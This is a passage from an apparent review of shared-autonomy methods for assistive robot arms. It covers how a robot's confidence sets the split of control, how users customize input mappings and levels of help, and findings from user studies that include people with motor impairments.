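β = (time steps × dimensions of control) / (2 × excess cost)

The formula for β includes the number of time steps because small inefficiencies build up during any long movement. The robot's weight is 1 − 1/β when β is above 1, and zero otherwise. After ten time steps of steering in three dimensions, an excess cost of 0.5 gives β = 30 and a robot weight of 0.97. An excess cost of 20.5 gives β = 0.73, so the robot's weight is zero and the user keeps full control.

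Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated seven-joint arm with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, the method did about as well as blending and better than no help. In two other tasks, people had to reach a goal the robot didn't know or pour from a cup, and their intended path passed near a goal it did know. Blending pulled the arm towards the known goal. The new method gave control back to the user, and people made smaller errors (p = .005) and pressed fewer keys (p = .0005) than with blending. Their results were close to those with no help.

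The robot also treats low confidence as a sign that it has something to learn. Participants demonstrated each new task five times, and the program learned a cost function from the demonstrations, which it added to its list. Afterwards, pouring took less effort and the motion was smoother than without help. For the simpler task of reaching a new goal, learning reduced effort but did not improve accuracy. Participants rated all the methods poorly on the two unfamiliar tasks until the robot had learned them, so although handing back control prevented harm, it did not seem especially helpful.

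Zurek and colleagues warn that the program could mistake very clumsy steering towards a known goal for a new task, and so withdraw help from the people who need it most. Exaggerated movement carries a milder form of this risk, because swinging wide also raises the excess cost of the right goal. In the earlier example with two objects, the wide path's cost is only about 0.9 units higher than the direct path's, which would barely lower the robot's weight. A much wider swing could make the robot give up control just as the user was trying to make the goal clear.

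### Showing the user what the robot has guessed

A user can correct a wrong guess sooner if the robot's motion reveals it. Dragan and Srinivasa noted in 2012 that common motion planners make this harder because they use random sampling and produce a different path each time, even for the same reach. They recommended planners that give efficient, repeatable motion, so users could get used to it. They also suggested that a robot could learn to move more clearly by asking people to guess where it was going.

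Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, signal the robot's guess by changing how easily it moves in different directions. Their system blends the user's command with the robot's as usual, then adds a force. When confidence in the goal is low, the force acts as a drag that is weakest in the direction the robot favours. At half the confidence threshold, moving directly against that direction meets three times the drag of moving along it. Above the threshold, the force pulls the arm, and the pull is stronger when the user's command agrees with the robot's intended direction.

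Twelve people used the system to grasp stationery from a desk, with either a game controller or a force-feedback device. In some trials they kept one goal throughout, and in others they had to switch goals partway when they heard a sound, sometimes more than once. Ordinary blending was faster than no help, but it did not significantly reduce disagreement, measured as the difference in direction between the user's and the robot's commands. When people switched back and forth, disagreement was higher with blending than with no help. The added force reduced both disagreement and completion time, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

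Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better communication, and participants reported that they could perceive and understand the robot's cues. But because the force also moves the arm, some of the improvement may come from stronger help. Lower disagreement could likewise mean either that the robot understood the user better or that the user gave in to the robot. Testing a version that displayed the same information without applying force would help separate the effect of communication from that of the force.

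## What users can customize: the mapping and the amount of help

Goal prediction and blending both start from U, so both depend on the retargeting function that turns the user's pose into a robot pose. Dragan and colleagues let users change this mapping while steering the robot. In later studies, users also set the amount of help.

### Correcting the mapping by example

The program keeps a ready-made starting mapping, f₀, and adds an offset, o, that it learns from the user:

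f(X) = f₀(X) + o(X)

X is the user's pose, and the offset starts at zero. The user can pause the robot and give an example, which pairs a human pose with its matching robot pose. The correction, a, is the difference between that robot pose and the one the current mapping would have produced. The program uses it to update the offset immediately, so the user can try the new mapping before deciding whether to give another example.

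The da Vinci surgical robot already offered a simpler adjustment. A surgeon can press a clutch to disconnect the controls, move to a comfortable position and resume. This shifts the mapping by the same amount everywhere. On HERB, a uniform shift that made it easier to reach an object on the far left could make objects in the middle harder to reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore made each correction fade with distance from the pose where the user gave it. At pose X, a correction given at pose Xᵢ moves the mapping by

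a · exp(−½ w(X − Xᵢ)²)

The number w controls how quickly the effect fades. The learning algorithm that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa adapted uses the same w for every example, but they wanted large corrections to affect a wider area of the mapping than small ones. A large correction usually means that the mapping is wrong over a wide area, while a small one is a local adjustment. They also had to protect the robot from sudden acceleration, because a tall, narrow bump in the mapping makes the robot's arm speed up and slow down sharply as the user's arm passes through it.

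One rule covers both needs. The curvature at the centre of the bump has size a × w, and if the program holds this at a constant c, then

w = c/a

The papers write α for the correction, but it has nothing to do with the arbitration weight.

Suppose c is 1 and the program applies each correction in full without discounting earlier ones. A correction of 0.5 gives w = 2 and shifts the mapping by about 0.39 at a distance of 0.5. A correction of 0.1 gives w = 10 and shifts the mapping by only 0.03 at the same distance. With w = 10, the larger correction would have bent the mapping five times as sharply at the centre of the correction.

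In the full algorithm, each new example also shrinks the offset learned from earlier ones. The limit on curvature holds only if the examples are far enough apart, because overlapping corrections add up. The program also can't detect mistakes, so a large accidental correction spreads as far as a large deliberate one.

### What six users did with it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the method with six students. The natural starting mapping copied shoulder and elbow angles directly, and the bad one added a large constant to one shoulder angle. Each student trained both mappings for general use, without knowing what the test would be, and stopped when satisfied. They then tried to grasp a bottle three times with each mapping, both trained and untrained. An attempt failed if the robot knocked over the bottle, hit the table or took more than 200 seconds.

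Training raised the success rate by an average of 40.1 percentage points across the two mappings. Success with the natural mapping fell slightly, so success with the bad mapping must have risen by more than 80 points, from below 20%. The bad mapping's success rate after training was 9.5 points higher than the natural mapping's before training. With so few users, the test supports only the weaker conclusion that it was no more than 10 points lower (p = .019).

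The study shows that novices can repair a badly wrong mapping, but the fault was easy to repair. The experimenters had added the same constant to a shoulder angle throughout the mapping, so shifting that angle back by the same amount everywhere would have removed the error. The study therefore does not show that users benefit from being able to change different areas of the mapping in different ways.

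The natural mapping is the more realistic case, since a designer would normally start with a sensible one. Some students explored it for a couple of minutes and left it unchanged. One made it much worse, and told the researchers, "I am not good at perceiving myself". While correcting the elbow angle, the student unknowingly rolled the shoulder, and the program learned the shoulder error along with the intended change. The student had also explored less of the robot's range than a more successful user, and missed the area where the bottle later stood.

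The students gave between 4 and 20 examples for the bad mapping, 11 on average, and the number of examples did not correlate significantly with performance.

Dragan and colleagues suspect that poor examples are a greater danger to good mappings than to bad ones. The user can see what to change when the robot's arm is obviously in the wrong place, but a subtle fault makes it harder to choose an example, and an unintended change can easily outweigh the intended one. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the concern comes from one student, and measurement noise or the lack of a known task could also explain why the natural mapping did not improve.

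The 2012 paper suggests a remedy that fits the student's problem well, an interface that shows users their own input before the program learns from it. Dragan and Srinivasa planned such an interface but did not test one in that study.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa also describe an expert user who could not grasp an object on HERB's far left within 200 seconds using the natural mapping. With customization, an expert took 27 seconds to give an example and complete the task, and the rest of the mapping stayed the same. This is the only evidence for local corrections, and the researchers present it as a demonstration of what is possible. They did not formally test whether novices could reach that level with practice.

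### Choosing controls from a menu

A settings menu avoids the problem of poor examples because the designers have checked that every option works. Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, studied this kind of customization with a Stretch, a wheeled home robot with one arm. Ten people with motor impairments and 13 without, from around the United States, steered it through a web browser. They could drive with buttons over the camera view or by pointing to a path on the floor. They could also choose whether the robot moved for two seconds per click, for as long as they held the button, or from one click until the next.

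Users had no clear favorite among the combinations. Slightly more than half of each group, with and without motor impairments, chose the path display for driving. Most people preferred to hold the button, but some without impairments chose the two-second steps because they were afraid of damaging the robot. Nobody with a motor impairment chose the steps, because repeated clicking was tiring.

Most participants drove faster with their own settings. With the arm, they were generally faster on the second attempt whichever settings they had, so practice mattered more than the settings. The final task was to put a piece of trash in a recycling bin. Everyone completed it with the default settings, but two people without impairments failed it with their own.

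Some of the gain in driving may reflect a poor default. With the button display, the robot moved in two-second steps by default, and a designer could have switched everyone to holding the button. But that would have shut out one participant, who controlled the cursor with a head array that could not press and hold. He could not complete the driving task with the path display's default setting because it required pressing and holding. His case is a stronger argument for customization than a few seconds saved, because he needed it to use the interface at all.

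Several participants wanted to change settings partway through the final task, for example to drive continuously and then use small steps to pick up the trash. Some found they could do this without the menu by briefly tapping the button in the mode meant for holding it.

### Letting users set the amount of help

Gopinath and colleagues let users adjust the curve that sets α from the robot's confidence. Users could set the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it stops increasing, and the maximum α. The timid and aggressive modes of 2013 correspond to different settings of this kind of curve.

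Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.2 and levels off at 0.6, where α reaches its maximum of 0.8. At a confidence of 0.4, α is 0.4. If the user asks for "more", both confidence thresholds fall by 0.1 and the maximum rises by 0.1, so α at a confidence of 0.4 rises to about 0.68. Changing all three numbers at once made the difference easier to feel. If the user's next request reversed direction, the step size halved so the setting would not swing back and forth.

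Seventeen people took part, four of them with spinal cord injuries. They used a joystick to steer a robot arm, to grasp an object in one task and to scoop from a bowl in another. The joystick controlled only some of the arm's movements at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. For each task, they first tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help, then asked for changes until they were satisfied. This took about ten minutes on average.

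Everyone settled on a level of help, but not always the fastest one. In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people were slower with their chosen level than with the maximum help they had already tried, by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds they switched modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that users considered something besides time and effort, probably including how much control they kept. But in the other 27 rounds the chosen level was not clearly slower, so wanting more control usually did not measurably slow people down.

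In the second round, injured users on average raised the amount of help (p = .020) and became faster, while uninjured users lowered it (p = .006), although this made them slower. A designer who tested only uninjured students, as Dragan and colleagues did, could easily set the help too low for the people who need it most.

Injured users were significantly slower than uninjured users with no help, minimum help and maximum help, but not with the level they had chosen (p = .096). The researchers call the two groups' performance statistically equivalent at the chosen level. That claim is too strong, because with only four injured users a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

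Users said what they wanted and an operator changed the numbers, so the results depend partly on how the operator interpreted phrases such as "a little more". The questionnaire also covered the help in general and did not compare the chosen level with the presets. The study shows that people can find a level of help they accept, but not that they found the best one for them.

### Why some people turn help down

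Preferences can differ even when two systems perform equally well. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), people wearing virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot through a forest with toxic pools that the robot could not detect. With shared control, the robot always drove, and the user shifted its planned path left or right. With switched control, the user could take over steering completely and then hand it back.

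Two experiments, each with 20 people, found no significant difference between switching and shared control in workload, completion time, exposure to the pools or feeling of control. Participants in the second also had to spot animals, which should have favoured shared control because it needed less steering, but the result was the same. Eleven people preferred switching in the first experiment and ten in the second. Those who preferred it often said it was simpler or gave them more control, while others said shared control took less effort, especially with the one-second delay in the connection.

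The roughly even split could mean that people have strong but opposite tastes, in which case a designer should offer both methods. But participants had to pick one, so it could also mean that many hardly cared. The reasons participants gave suggest that at least some had a real preference, though a personality questionnaire about how much people feel in control of events did not predict which method they chose.

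Experience is a better clue in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who compared three rules for α in SAPS, their system built on a pretrained robot model. Under the "takeover" rule, the robot has full control until the user touches the controls, and then the user has full control. The second rule sets α to 0.5 whenever the user steers. The third sets α by how well the two commands agree, from close to 1 when they point the same way to 0.5 at right angles and close to 0 when they are opposed.

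On a real robot arm, able-bodied participants succeeded in 34.5% of attempts by direct control and 77.4% with takeover, while the robot alone succeeded in 8.3%. None of the 13 people who ranked the methods on the real arm put direct control first. Six chose takeover, which also gives users complete control, but only when they ask for it. In effect, they set the amount of help from moment to moment by touching or releasing the controls.

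By contrast, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced at controlling robots, ranked direct control first both on the real arm and in simulation, even though he was faster with help. Working at home with large joysticks and buttons, he completed tasks on the real arm 15.5% faster with help and succeeded just as often. In simulation, he was 16.9% faster with help and succeeded more often.

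His workload scores on the real arm help explain why he preferred direct control. He rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, about half the average among the able-bodied participants, and that of the three kinds of help at between 36.7 and 44.2. Help that saves time can still demand more attention from someone who steers easily, because he has to watch and correct the robot. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in simulation two of the three kinds of help reduced his workload and he still preferred direct control.

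Zhou and colleagues point to his expertise and his lack of training with SAPS. They also didn't tell him which method was active, so he had to work out how the robot would respond while doing the task. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) supports the idea that familiarity matters. By the final day of that study, shared autonomy was faster than direct control, with a similar workload and higher usability ratings. The benefit was largest when the robot had to travel between rooms or line up with distant objects. When the user could see the object up close, direct control was sometimes just as fast. Because the value of help changes with the task, a single permanent setting seems unwise even for one person.

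### Which decisions users want to keep

Setting α is one way to divide the work between the user and the robot. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied a feeding robot that always moved by itself but could leave certain decisions to the user. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, and how and when it approached the mouth. In each partly autonomous version, the robot made one of these decisions. Ten people with mobility impairments ate with the robot, and eight more watched videos of it.

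The researchers found no significant differences between the levels of autonomy. Participants said the low-autonomy version took more effort than the fully autonomous robot they had used earlier, but they would still use it. Handing over just one decision did not seem to reduce the effort. People with more severe impairments rated the autonomy-related questions higher (p < .03), which fits Gopinath and colleagues' study, where injured users chose to increase the help.

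Participants said they could accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth properly about 25% of the time. Both figures exceed the 16% error rate at which takeovers stopped saving time on HERB. The comparison is loose because these are stated tolerances and the feeding robot always recovered after one mistake. A person who cannot otherwise eat alone may also accept delays that a student in a laboratory would not. One participant estimated that picking up and eating a piece of fruit by steering a robot arm directly would take 45 minutes, compared with about a minute and a half in the study.

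Some participants who wanted the robot to be more autonomous still wanted to make some choices themselves. One participant with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide the rest, but added, "what I do want to control is the speed". Another preferred the robot to act by itself and ask for instructions only after it had failed.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a later feeding robot that gave users both kinds of control. They could set the arm's waiting positions, its speed near the face, how far from the mouth it stopped and whether it continued without confirmation. They could also pause it or steer it directly at any time. A co-author with quadriplegia, who had helped design the system, used it at home for five days and fed himself ten meals.

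He adjusted the arm's positions to suit his bed, wheelchair, laptop and mouth-operated joystick, and tried out the movements before eating. This gave him the kind of check that the student with poor body awareness had lacked in 2012. But when the researchers discussed letting him customize the robot's model of obstacles around him, he told them to automate it.

In some lighting, the robot could not reliably find his face, and he did not want it to approach his eyes. He could steer the fork to his mouth himself, but this took many separate movements and was tiring. So he changed the arm's resting position until turning a single joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth, which he could then do with one button press.
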